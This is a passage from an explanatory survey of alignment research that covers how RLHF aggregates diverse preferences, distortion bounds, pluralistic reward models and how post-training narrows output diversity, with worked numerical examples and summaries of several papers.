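The value of κ also matters, because how often people choose an answer can reflect how strongly they prefer it. People who are nearly indifferent will sometimes pick B, while people who find A worthless almost never pick A. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses a κ of about 4.6 as an illustration. At that value, users in the majority would choose A only 61% of the time, A would win 37% of all comparisons, and the reward model would correctly score B higher. The reward model wrongly scores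 A higher only when κ is above about 16, where a user who values one answer 0.1 more than another picks it at least five times in six. The example therefore shows what can happen when people choose consistently, not what usually happens.

Collecting more comparisons would not reveal which case applies. Suppose the minority values B at 0.1 instead of 1, and the majority makes up 59.3% of users instead of 60%. With κ at 40, A again wins 58.9% of comparisons, so the data look the same. But A is now the better answer, with an average utility of 0.41 against 0.40. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Numerical ratings could in principle recover it if people used the rating scale in the same way.

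They also tested what happens when real preference data combine different standards. In one part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, annotators chose the more helpful response, and in the other they chose the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on each part and on both together, then scored pairs of safe and harmful responses to prompts designed to defeat safety training. The model trained on harmlessness scored the harmful response higher in 3.7% of pairs, compared with 52.4% for the model trained on helpfulness and 25.1% for the model trained on both. The researchers also trained models that estimate a range of scores for each response. In one version, differences between responses explained 89% and 77% of the variation in scores for the separate parts, but only 53% for the combined data. Such a model can flag responses that annotators judged by different standards, although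 it can't show how much the difference matters to them.

### Average utility as the yardstick

The conclusion that B is better depends on adding up utilities across people. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends this practice with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that individuals and society both satisfy the standard axioms for choosing under uncertainty, that society treats people symmetrically, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. Then society must rank prospects by the sum of individual utilities.

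The theorem does not explain how to put different people's utilities on one scale, so the minority's 1 and the majority's 0.7 in the example may not be comparable. Even so, B remains the better answer unless a unit of the minority's utility counts for less than 15% of a unit of the majority's. When the groups are closer in size or strength of feeling, the choice of scale could decide which answer is better. Someone who cares most about the worst-off users would also choose B here, because A gives the minority nothing, but the two standards can favour different answers in other cases.

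### What random variety can achieve

The rise from 0.42 to 0.59 comes entirely from giving A less often, not from diversity itself. The table shows the outcomes of several policies when each user receives one answer.

| Policy | Share of answers that are A | Mean reward, compared with always A | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100% | 0 | 0.42 |
| A as often as it wins comparisons | 59% | −0.15 | 0.56 |
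| Even mix | 50% | −0.18 | 0.59 |
| Always B | 0% | −0.36 | 0.76 |
| Each user's favourite | 60% | −0.14 | 0.82 |

If the model can't tell users apart, no random mix of answers can have a higher average utility than the best single answer, just as no mix can have a higher mean reward than the highest-scoring answer. This holds for any number of answers and any pattern of tastes. In the example, the best single answer is B, with an average utility of 0.76. Variety helped because the reward model scored a different answer highest. If it had scored B highest, switching from B to an even mix would have lowered average utility to 0.59, and the fall in mean reward would have reflected a real loss to users.

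A developer who doesn't know which of two answers is better might still mix them as a hedge, since an even mix always achieves at least half the average utility of the better answer. This limits the worst outcome but doesn't raise the expected one, because whatever the developer believes about users, some single answer is expected to do at least as well as the mix.

The second and last rows of the table have nearly the same proportions of A and B, but their average utilities are 0.56 and 0.82 because they differ in who gets which answer. A model that gives each answer as often as people prefer it, as distributional pluralism requires, will often give A to someone who wanted B. Mean reward cannot be used to detect these mismatches, because it depends only on how often the model gives each answer.

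Users can also do the matching themselves if they see several answers. If a model deliberately offers both A and B, each user can take the better one. Average utility is then 0.82, the same as if the model already knew each user's favourite, apart from the time spent reading. Independent samples provide that choice less reliably. With two samples from the even mix, half of users see the same answer twice, and average utility is 0.705, below the 0.76 from always giving B. Three samples raise it only to 0.7625. Unlike cumulative utility in NoveltyBench, this calculation counts only the best answer each user sees.

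Matching answers to users can add more when users disagree more strongly about their favourites. In the example, it adds only 0.06 to the best single answer, because the majority likes B nearly as much as A. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes a case with two answers and two equally common types of user, where each type values a different answer at 1 and the other at 0. Every random mix of the two answers has an average utility of 0.5, while a model that can identify the types reaches 1.

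Brodkey and colleagues propose a training method for models that have some information about their users, for example from saved settings or earlier conversations. The developer lists groups of users in advance, and these may overlap. Using a single comparison from each user, the method learns one policy that gives each combination of groups its own distribution of answers. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, with simulated comparisons for training and held-out ratings for evaluation. For each group, they divided the average utility of the best fixed mix of coffees by the average utility the group received. In the worst-served group this ratio averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for a method that treats everyone alike, so the group received roughly 93% of what the best fixed mix would have given it, instead of 78%. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among the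 possible answers to a prompt, but the test used real human tastes and measured utility directly.

This sort of personalisation could give each user the same answer every time, while giving different users different answers. Varied answers can also be valuable when no individual user gains from them. In the anthology of AI-assisted stories, for example, readers of the whole collection lose out when the stories are too similar. The limit on random mixing doesn't apply there, because it assumes that each user's benefit depends only on the answer that user receives.

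### How much average utility training can lose

Gölz and colleagues ask how bad the outcome can be when a developer has only comparisons to work with. They define the distortion of a training method as the highest possible value of

best achievable average utility / average utility of the trained model.

The model must stay within a set KL divergence of a reference model, and the best achievable utility is calculated under the same limit. A distortion of 2 means the method always achieves at least half of the best possible average utility. In the two-group example, the best average utility is 0.76 and always giving A achieves 0.42, a ratio of 1.81.

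They prove that if each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (κ/2) × (1 + e^−κ) / (1 − e^−κ)

for every population when the list of answers is long. The proof describes a population with one special answer. A small minority values that answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the majority values it at 0 and all the others at a tiny amount. The sizes of the two groups are such that every answer wins exactly half its comparisons. The comparisons then contain no clue about which answer is special, so with many answers a developer will almost certainly miss it. Yet its average utility is D times that of any other answer, because strong preferences have limited influence on choices. Once a user picks the special answer nearly every time, valuing it even more hardly changes the data.

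Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats in more than half of comparisons, rather than fitting a reward to each answer. Such a policy loses no more than half of its comparisons with the policy that has the highest average utility, and Gölz and colleagues show that this keeps its average utility within a factor of D of the highest. If a user would choose a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time, κ is about 4.6 and D is about 2.34, so Nash learning achieves at least 43% of the best possible average utility. When κ is 40, D is 20 and the guarantee is only 5%.

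A method with the best possible guarantee can still fail to give the best answer in a particular case. If users' choices are as consistent as in the two-group example, Nash learning without a limit on divergence will always give A, because A beats B in most comparisons. This is the same error as with a reward model, and the answers are just as uniform.

The results for RLHF are worse. Without a limit on divergence from the reference model, its distortion is at most D², which is about 5.5 when κ is 4.6. With such a limit, its distortion can grow exponentially with κ. In the example that shows this, there are three answers, and nearly all the comparisons involve one that the reference model almost never gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well but ranks the other two answers in the wrong order, and the trained model can only choose between those two. If the two answers in a pair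 shown to annotators are not drawn independently, the distortion can be arbitrarily large.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential result to this mismatch between the answers that annotators compare and those that the reference model gives. It analyses a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards. In a representative range of penalty strengths, the distortion of this version grows roughly in proportion to κ and to the size of the mismatch, measured on a logarithmic scale. When the compared answers come from the reference model, the distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. A plain-language summary of the paper concludes that RLHF does not usually break down simply because users have diverse preferences. This is reassuring about the most extreme losses, but with a guarantee proportional to κ, training can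 still pick the worse of two answers, as in the two-group example.

These bounds describe the worst-case population, with one prompt, a fixed list of answers, unlimited comparisons and the same value of κ for everyone. They do not measure the loss in a deployed model, which is trained on limited data and has to generalise across prompts. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites a finding by Shirali and colleagues that the gap between pooled RLHF and a method based on average choice probabilities depends on how widely preferences are spread. Estimating the loss on a real task would therefore require data on both that spread and κ.

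Distortion, like the pilot study's ratio of quality scores, depends on where zero is on the scale. If users in the two-group example got an extra 1 from either answer, the distortion from always giving A would fall from 1.81 to 1.24.

### How training amplifies a majority

A reward model that ranks answers by wins need not eliminate the losers, but training against it often does. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, rewrite the optimal policy in terms of votes. If a share p of people prefer y in a choice between two answers, the optimal policy gives y a probability proportional to

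π₀(y) × p^(1/β).

This is the earlier formula for the optimal policy, with the reward gap written as the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one answer to the other. Training raises those odds to the power 1/β. Slocum and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100. If 80% of people prefer one answer and the reference model gives both equally often, a model trained with β at 0.1 gives the preferred answer 99.9999% of the time.

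In the two-group example, the odds in favour of A are only 1.43 to 1. With β at 0.1 and an even reference model, they become 37 to 1, so the trained model gives A 97% of the time and average utility is 0.43. With β at 0.01, B effectively disappears, and the minority loses the answer it needs because of a 59% majority that barely cares which answer it gets.

Amplification makes users better off if the majority's favourite also has the highest average utility and the model can't tell users apart. It also helps when split votes come from mistakes rather than different tastes. Slocum and colleagues note that annotators disagree on 37% of comparisons in the HH-RLHF data, and that much of this is probably noise. If everyone wants the same answer but sometimes picks another by accident, a policy that follows the majority avoids the errors that a policy matching the vote shares would repeat.

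To control amplification, they split the KL penalty in two. One term, with weight α, rewards a spread of answers, and the other, with weight β, keeps the model close to the reference. The optimal probability of y is then proportional to

π₀(y)^(β/α) × p^(1/α).

Ordinary training sets α equal to β. Setting α to 1 makes the policy follow the vote shares, adjusted by the reference model. The method worked best between these two settings. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise in the data may explain why quality fell when α was high. Models trained with a larger α were also less overconfident on the multiple-choice benchmarks TruthfulQA and MMLU. Those questions have correct answers, so the result concerns factual confidence and is only indirect evidence about how well a model represents differences of opinion.

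### Several reward models instead of one

Another way to keep minority preferences is to train several reward models. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) looks for a small, weighted set of reward models that is pairwise calibrated, meaning that for every pair of answers, the total weight of the models that score the first answer higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. In the two-group example, a model that scores A higher could have a weight of 0.59 and one that scores B higher a weight of 0.41. Developers would then train a separate language model with each reward model.

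Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard, even for one prompt with known vote shares, but an approximately calibrated set can be small. If a researcher picked k annotators at random and could copy their preferences exactly, the expected squared error for a pair would be at most 1/(4k). With 25 annotators, it would be at most 0.01, however large the population. Halpern and colleagues also prove that removing reward models that represent extreme views need not increase the error much.

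Their practical method trains one reward model to fit the vote shares, then adds others one at a time to fit the remaining error, adjusting all the weights after each addition. They applied it to four datasets with several judgements per pair: MultiPref, PersonalLLM, HelpSteer2 and a set of Reddit summaries. The average majority ranged from 63% in MultiPref to 84% in the Reddit data. The judgements came from model-based scores in PersonalLLM and from human annotators in the other three datasets. Sets of two to four reward models, all built on Llama-3-8B, had a lower squared error on new prompts than the best possible single ranking of the answers. The benefit of adding more models mostly levelled off at around six.

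To check that the reward models in a set differed, the researchers had them rank 100 answers to each of 50 prompts. The rankings were distinct, though the models trained on the Reddit summaries produced the most similar ones.

A single ranking is a weak baseline because it treats every vote as unanimous. When 59% of people prefer A, it predicts 100% or 0%, so its squared error is at least 0.17. A single Bradley–Terry model also gives probabilities, and in the two-group example it correctly predicts 59%. The advantage of several reward models is that each represents a consistent point of view, so a developer can train a separate model on each.

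How much users gain depends on how the developer uses those models. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing answers from all of them, choosing one model based on the user's stated preferences, or picking one at random according to the models' weights. In the two-group example, showing both answers or choosing the right model would give an average utility of 0.82, while random sampling would give 0.56. The weights still reflect how many people prefer an answer, not how strongly they prefer it. The experiments measured agreement with votes and did not test whether users would be more satisfied.

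### What people want and what models offer

The two-group example assumes that annotators have seen both answers. If a model almost never writes B, annotators can't vote for it, and no way of combining their votes will recover the missing preference. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied this problem at Meta in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveying 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample in each country.

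The researchers prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for writing help or travel recommendations, and each person saw 20 of them. For each prompt, people chose among four responses in a local language. One was the default response of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The researchers had curated the other three so that two expressed opposing values and one balanced them. The main analysis covers two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from economic and physical security to individual self-expression. A choice scored 1 if it was at the secular or self-expression end, 0.5 if it was the balanced response, and 0 if it was at the other end. Each person's position on a dimension was the average of their scores on it.

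In all five countries, people's positions centred roughly on the balanced response but spread into every combination of values. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had GPT-4o classify the responses. GPT-4o agreed with the known labels of the curated responses in 80% to 91% of cases, depending on the language and dimension. In English, nearly every model's average score fell in the secular and self-expression quadrant. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and security values.

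Zhang and colleagues report that the English responses match only 41% of human preferences. This is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on each of two dimensions. The figure compares people's scores with the models' scores, so it does not mean the other 59% were dissatisfied. Someone just below the cutoff might like the models' answers almost as much as someone just above it. The main analysis also leaves out every choice of the default Llama response. The share of people who chose that response would be more direct evidence of whether the default served them badly.

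Chance probably also accounts for a good deal of the spread in human scores. About 70% of the prompts concerned the two dimensions, so a typical person saw about seven prompts for each dimension. Someone who picked among the three curated responses at random would have an average score near 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. Each model answered all the prompts, so its scores would vary less by chance, which makes people look more different from one another, relative to the models, than they are. Chance doesn't explain why the models as a group score to one side of the typical person, and this is stronger evidence that their defaults leave out common preferences.

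The answers that annotators would normally compare also cover a narrow range. When the researchers sampled four responses to a prompt from one model, the set included a traditional response only 15% of the time and a security-oriented one 30% of the time, on average across the models. Choosing words more randomly did not consistently help. Asking a model to write four responses together "that represent diverse values" raised the figures to 60% and 53%.

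The way candidate responses were generated also affected what models could learn. The researchers took prompts from PRISM, an existing preference dataset, and had GPT-4o choose the response that better fitted a given value. They then trained two Llama models on these choices, separately for each value. When the candidates were ordinary samples, even from 21 different models, the trained models beat the originals only about as often as chance would predict. When one model had written the candidates together, the trained models won about 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o also judged the evaluation, so the win rates may be too high, but the comparison between the datasets used the same judge.

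Zhang and colleagues used this way of generating candidates to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and annotators explained their choices in 44% of them. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses, and the typical annotator took part in 26 conversations. Researchers can therefore study how opinion divides on a single prompt and whether a person's preferences are stable across prompts. The choices still don't show how much each person cares, but researchers may sometimes be able to use the written explanations to tell a slight preference from a strong one.

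## How much of the lost diversity consisted of poor answers

Whether users lose anything when alignment narrows a model's answers depends on which answers disappear. If a base model gives ten different answers and six are off topic, a model that gives only the other four has lost more than half of the measured diversity but no relevant answers. Several studies have tried to separate the poor answers from the good ones, and the proportions vary widely by task.

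### Several views in one answer

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that most of the apparent loss has two harmless causes: alignment suppresses unhelpful content, and it combines information from several of the base model's answers into one longer answer. They tested this on 434 short questions about disputed topics (ConflictingQA) and 50 open-ended requests for information or advice (LIMA-OE). For each question, they drew five answers from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model, five from its aligned version, Llama 2 Chat, and five from the base model with examples of good answers in its prompt. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5. Word overlap in the table is the share of distinct word stems that two answers to the same question have in common.

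| Questions | Model | Helpfulness | Word overlap | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConflictingQA | Base | 2.21 | 0.17 | 37 |
| ConflictingQA | Base with examples | 4.00 | 0.23 | 203 |
| ConflictingQA | Chat | 4.78 | 0.36 | 412 |
| LIMA-OE | Base | 3.08 | 0.11 | 149 |
| LIMA-OE | Base with examples | 4.34 | 0.24 | 261 |
| LIMA-OE | Chat | 4.94 | 0.34 | 552 |

The researchers then looked for useful content that the Chat model had dropped. They paired base answers with a Chat answer to the same question and measured how much of the base answer the Chat answer covered, first by word overlap and then by asking GPT-4 whether the base answer contained anything new. Base answers with a lot of content missing from the Chat answer were usually unhelpful, and the helpful ones were usually covered.

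On ConflictingQA, GPT-4 also classified each answer as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side, while most of the Chat model's presented both. The Chat model's five answers to a question also agreed with one another more often than the base model's did. Distributional pluralism therefore fell, but so-called Overton pluralism rose, which requires a single answer to cover the range of reasonable views. A workshop version of *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* describes this as a shift from one kind of pluralism to the other, not an overall loss of diversity.

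The evidence that nothing useful disappeared is weaker than the evidence for this shift. Word overlap penalises short answers. If a base answer has 20 distinct words and all of them appear in a Chat answer with 200, the overlap is only 10%, although nothing is missing. GPT-4's coverage ratings avoid this problem, but the helpfulness ratings apply to whole answers. A one-line answer with an unusual and valuable suggestion could get a low rating because it is short, and the suggestion would count as unhelpful content. Rating each suggestion separately would test this more directly.

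Presenting both sides also doesn't always improve an answer. ConflictingQA includes a question about whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and a balanced answer would give a baseless claim too much credit. Only some kinds of answer can combine the content of several others. A list of tips for managing time can include the best of five shorter lists, but one story can't replace five different stories.

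Lake and colleagues also tested whether the base model could already produce the answers of the aligned Chat model. They gave the base model example answers from the Chat model and a summary of the answer it had to match. On LIMA-OE, the closest of the base model's five attempts overlapped with the Chat answer about as much as two Chat answers overlapped with each other (0.33 against 0.34). This supports the view that alignment mainly selects from what the base model can already produce, although the summaries contained much of the answers' content.

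### Counting only the answers that pass

A more direct approach is to discard poor answers before measuring diversity. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, do this with a measure of effective diversity. For K answers to one prompt, it is

effective diversity = (number of distinct valid answers) / K.

Suppose one model writes 32 programs, of which 8 work and all 8 are different. Its effective diversity is 8/32, or 0.25. Another model also writes 32 programs, of which 24 work but only 12 are distinct, so its effective diversity is 12/32, or 0.375. The second model's working programs are more repetitive, but it gives the user more distinct ones.

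For programming, the researchers removed the task from 108 competition problems, leaving only a description of the input, such as a list of tuples of four numbers. The model had to write some function that processes this input. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input. Two programs counted as the same if they returned identical results on all of them. The researchers sampled 32 programs per problem from Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 base models and from versions with different kinds of further training.

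Models trained on preferences had higher effective diversity than models trained only on demonstrations, by 0.77 standard deviations. On an embedding measure that ignored quality, they scored 1.86 standard deviations lower. Among valid programs only, they also had more repeats, by 1.31 standard deviations. Preference training therefore removed some variety among working programs, but it produced enough additional working programs to raise effective diversity overall. Reinforcement learning accounted for most of the gain. The difference between models trained only on demonstrations and those trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses preference pairs without a separate reward model, was not statistically significant.

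The standard of quality here is low. A program that returns the length of the list is as valid as one that does something interesting, so the result is more about avoiding failures than finding good ideas.

Stories have no equivalent of running a program, so for 100 creative writing prompts the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini score each story's quality V and each pair's similarity, both from 0 to 1. The effective distance between stories a and b is

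V(a) × V(b) × (1 − similarity(a, b)).

Quality enters the score twice, so raising every story's quality from 0.6 to 0.9 multiplies the score by 2.25 even if the stories remain just as similar to each other.

Shypula and colleagues report that preference-trained models also scored higher on this measure, by 1.54 standard deviations over models trained on demonstrations. The raw scores in their appendix do not support this. In the twelve matched comparisons between DPO and demonstrations alone, DPO scored higher in six and lower in six, with an average difference close to zero. Reinforcement learning scored higher in four of nine comparisons. With the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 models and no examples in the prompt, the demonstration-trained model scored 22.8 out of 100 and the one trained with reinforcement learning scored 16.0. The second model's average quality was higher, at 92 against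 68, but here that did not make up for the lost variety. The programming result is therefore better evidence that preference training can increase effective diversity.

Even for programming, the ranking could depend on how many answers each model generates. In the earlier example, suppose the first model keeps producing new programs while the second can produce only 20 different ones. After 320 attempts, the first has produced 80 distinct working programs and the second at most 20.

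The ranking also depends on the prompt. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found that fewer than 20% of base models' outputs were valid when the prompt described the task without giving examples. With several examples in the prompt, base models were still less reliable than instruction-tuned ones, but they produced more unique valid outputs from the same number of samples. Some of a base model's failures thus occur because the prompt doesn't make the task clear enough, and a better prompt can produce good answers that alignment made rare.

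### Diversity among correct answers

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much diversity disappears even when only correct answers count. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released checkpoints from each stage of training. The 13 checkpoints, each with about 7 billion parameters, comprise:

- the base model;
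- three stages of the Think model, which learned to reason at length before answering, first from demonstrations, then with DPO and finally with reinforcement learning;
- three stages of the Instruct model, which went through the same kinds of training with different data and answers directly;
- six RL-Zero models, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The researchers tested them on 15 tasks, with 16 answers per prompt and up to 817 prompts per task. They measured diversity mainly by the average embedding distance between answers to the same prompt. For the Think models, they compared only the final answers, without the reasoning. Averaged over all tasks, diversity fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 for the finished Think model and 0.11 for Instruct.

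On six tasks with checkable answers, they calculated diversity twice: once among all 16 answers (Dₐ) and once among the correct ones (D꜀). The share of the loss that persists among correct answers is

(fall in D꜀) / (fall in Dₐ).

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, diversity among all answers fell from 0.172 for the base model to 0.051 for Think, a drop of 0.121. Among correct answers it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a drop of 0.085. About 70% of the loss therefore remains after excluding wrong answers.

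The paper's discussion gives lower shares than its detailed results imply. The table shows both, with the last two columns calculated from the detailed results for the finished models.

| Task | Share given in the discussion | Instruct, calculated | Think, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following format instructions) | 83% | 91% | 95% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 57–64% | 65% | 70% |
| MATH-Algebra | 57–64% | 70% | 71% |
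| MATH-Geometry | 57–64% | 60% | 71% |
| MBPP (programming) | 38% | 62% | 65% |
| HumanEval (programming) | under 10% | 10% | – |

The order of the tasks is roughly the same in the paper's discussion and its detailed results. Most of the diversity loss on IFEval remains among correct answers, while very little does on HumanEval. The discrepancy matters most for MBPP, where most of the loss comes from removing errors according to the discussion, but from narrowing among correct programs according to the detailed results. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that Lake and colleagues' explanation and the opposing view, that the loss is harmful, are each partly right, to a degree that depends on the task.

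Losing a large share of the diversity among correct answers can still mean losing little diversity in absolute terms. On GSM8K, the base model got about 8.5 of 16 answers right, and those correct answers had a Vendi score (the effective number of distinct answers) of only 1.7, so there was little variety to lose. The finished models scored between 1.3 and 1.6 on most of the checkable tasks. On IFEval, diversity among correct answers fell much more for Instruct, from 0.333 to 0.155.

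### What counts as correct

The low figure for HumanEval is unreliable because the base model solved few of the problems. Measuring diversity among correct answers requires at least two correct answers per problem, and the base model found one or more for only 14% of the 164 problems, or about 23. Its score therefore comes from at most 23 problems, while the finished models' scores come from nearly all 164. If those 23 were easy problems with one obvious solution, the base model's correct programs would look less varied than they would on the full set, and the persisting share would be too low. Comparing only problems that both models solved at least twice would remove this bias. GSM8K is much less prone to it because the base model solved about 95% of the problems at least once.

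An analysis of program structure gives similar results for the two programming tasks. It split each correct program into small pieces of syntax and compared programs in pairs, scoring their distance from 0 to 1, with higher scores for pairs that shared fewer pieces. On HumanEval, the distance was 0.59 for both the base model and Instruct. On MBPP, it fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.69 for Instruct and 0.59 for Think. The MBPP comparison is better supported because the base model solved 54% of those problems at least once, so correct programs probably did become somewhat less varied.

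The high figure for IFEval has a different weakness. An answer is correct on this test if it obeys checkable instructions, such as those about format, even if it is dull, confused or beside the point. Some of the 83% may therefore consist of poor answers. In mathematics, too, a correct final answer can come with a muddled explanation or be followed by unrelated text, and both would increase the embedding distance.

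Pass@k, another common test, can't identify the lost answers. It measures the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, and *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) points out that this depends only on the total probability of a correct answer. If a model solves a problem half the time, its pass@k is the same whether it always uses one method or divides its correct answers among five. A model could therefore lose four of the five methods without any change in its pass@k.

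### Narrowing that comes from the training data

If alignment only removed poor answers, the source of the training data should matter little once the models perform equally well. Karouzos and colleagues found that the two main lines of Olmo 3, Think and Instruct, lost diversity at different stages. Think lost 62% of the base model's diversity when it learned from demonstrations, and almost nothing overall after that. Instruct lost 38% at that stage and another 23% during DPO. They suggest that Think lost diversity so early because its demonstrations came from only two teacher models, while Instruct's came from several sources.

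The first Instruct checkpoint offers a partial test, because its developers made it by training the first Think checkpoint further on the broader data. On summaries of Reddit posts, diversity rose from 0.17 to 0.27. The share of summaries that GPT-4.1-mini preferred to a reference also rose, from 32% to 72%, so the greater variety did not come from worse summaries. On news articles, diversity also rose, but the preferred share fell from 97% to 20% on one dataset and from 96% to 52% on another. The new data differed in more than the number of sources, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of adding sources. Still, it shows that the variety missing from a narrow model can be good on one task and poor on a similar one.

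The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, along with many of its errors. They solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

### Stories and contested questions

No program can check whether a story is correct, so Karouzos and colleagues could not divide the diversity lost in creative writing into good and bad answers, and they report quality and diversity separately. Embedding diversity among stories fell by about 63%, from 0.54 for the base model to 0.20 for both finished models. GPT-4.1-mini preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's in over 97% of comparisons.

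The comparisons show that an aligned story usually beats a base one, but they do not show that nearly all of the lost stories were bad. Suppose every aligned story deserves an 8 out of 10, while half of the base model's stories deserve a 7 and the other half a 2. The aligned model would win every comparison, although half of the base model's stories were worth reading. Separating the acceptable stories from the poor ones would require a threshold for acceptability and human ratings of both models' stories. Automated judges are a weak substitute because, as Jiang and colleagues found, their ratings of open-ended answers agree only loosely with people's.

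Win rates near 100% are also insensitive to further improvement. The first Instruct checkpoint already won 93% of comparisons with the base model, with a diversity of 0.28. Later training raised the win rate to 97% and lowered diversity to 0.20. These figures can't show whether the gain in quality was worth the additional loss of diversity, because both checkpoints were compared with the same weak base model. Comparing the two checkpoints' stories directly would be more informative.

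On contested questions, it is unclear what would count as an error. Karouzos and colleagues used prompts from PRISM, which includes value-laden and controversial topics, and found that diversity fell by 78% for both finished models. If someone asks whether a country should lower its voting age, a filter should not remove either "yes" or "no". A filter that kept only the majority's answer would make the lost diversity look like poor quality by definition.

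The fall on PRISM doesn't show that opinions disappeared, either. Lake and colleagues' explanation, that each answer covers every side, could apply here too. Karouzos and colleagues also used a language model to judge whether pairs of answers contradicted each other. On a scale where values above 1 mean that contradiction outweighs agreement, the base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. Think's answers still contradicted each other slightly more than they agreed, but Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the answers took different positions or were just inconsistent. Researchers could find out what is missing by listing the main positions on each question in advance and counting how many appear in each answer and across all 16.

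### Answer length

Aligned models usually write longer answers, and length affects most measures of diversity. Longer texts repeat common words more often, so the share of distinct phrases falls even when the ideas are different. Embeddings average over the whole text, which can hide differences between the parts of a long answer. Both effects make longer answers look more alike, which would exaggerate the loss of diversity from alignment. In Lake and colleagues' data, the Chat model's answers to disputed questions were about eleven times as long as the base model's.

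Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, argue that comparisons between base and aligned models have neglected this confounder. Their measure adds up the model's uncertainty about the next token over the whole answer, including its uncertainty about when to stop. The average of this sum is the total entropy of the model's answers:

H(N, Y | X) = H(N | X) + H(Y | N, X),

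where X is the prompt, N is the answer's length and Y is its text. The first term on the right measures how unpredictable the length is, and the second measures how unpredictable the text is once the length is known. A model with fewer choices at each step can have a higher total if it takes more steps. For example, 600 tokens with an average entropy of 0.6 give a total of 360, while 300 tokens with an average of 1 give 300.

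The researchers drew 100 answers to each of 100 prompts on four tasks, from base and aligned versions of three models. Entropy per token fell in every case, and total entropy also fell in mathematics, programming and sentence completion. The table gives the results for stories. The branching factor is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would produce the same uncertainty.

| Model | Branching factor, base | Branching factor, aligned | Total entropy, base | Total entropy, aligned |
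|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.03 | 2.11 | 445 | 454 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.24 | 3.07 | 1,320 | 471 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 8.68 | 2.16 | 692 | 892 |

Total entropy rose for two of the three models, although Qwen's increase was well within the margin of error. These totals don't show that aligned models tell a wider range of stories. Every choice between synonyms adds to the entropy, so a long story with a fixed plot can have a higher total than a short one with many possible plots.

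Cheng and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts the embedding distance between answers (how far they differ in meaning) from their length, their entropy per token, the task and whether the model was aligned. At the same length and an average level of entropy per token, aligned models' answers were less diverse in meaning, so length does not account for all of the loss. On the fitted model's scale, a distance of 0.30 for a base model would correspond to about 0.24 for an aligned one. The gap narrows as entropy rises, because diversity in meaning increases with entropy about three times as steeply for aligned models as for base models. But aligned models usually have much lower entropy per token, and this comparison holds entropy constant, so it probably understates the full difference.

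Karouzos and colleagues also conclude that length doesn't explain their results. They note that answers to GSM8K and the question-answering test TruthfulQA are about the same length, 137 and 142 words, but have very different diversity, 0.13 and 0.26. This compares different tasks, whereas the concern is that aligned models write longer answers than base models on the same task. Their results for summaries are more relevant, because the task itself limits length. On XSum, a collection of news articles with very short summaries, the finished models lost about 80% of the base model's diversity, more than the average over all tasks.

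*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) tested five ways of rewording requests, and all five increased the variety of answers. The most effective wording, which asked the model to write as a poet, also made answers about 26% shorter. The paper cites this as evidence that length cannot explain the gains, but if the measure penalises length, shorter answers would look more varied anyway. Stronger evidence against that explanation comes from a wording that made the typical answer three times as long and still increased diversity.

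Researchers can also control length during training. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) adds a penalty to the reward that keeps average story length close to that of the instruction-tuned model used for comparison. This makes differences in diversity easier to interpret, but it removes some variety that readers may want, since a collection could reasonably include both a one-page story and a ten-page one.

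## Whether quality and diversity can rise together

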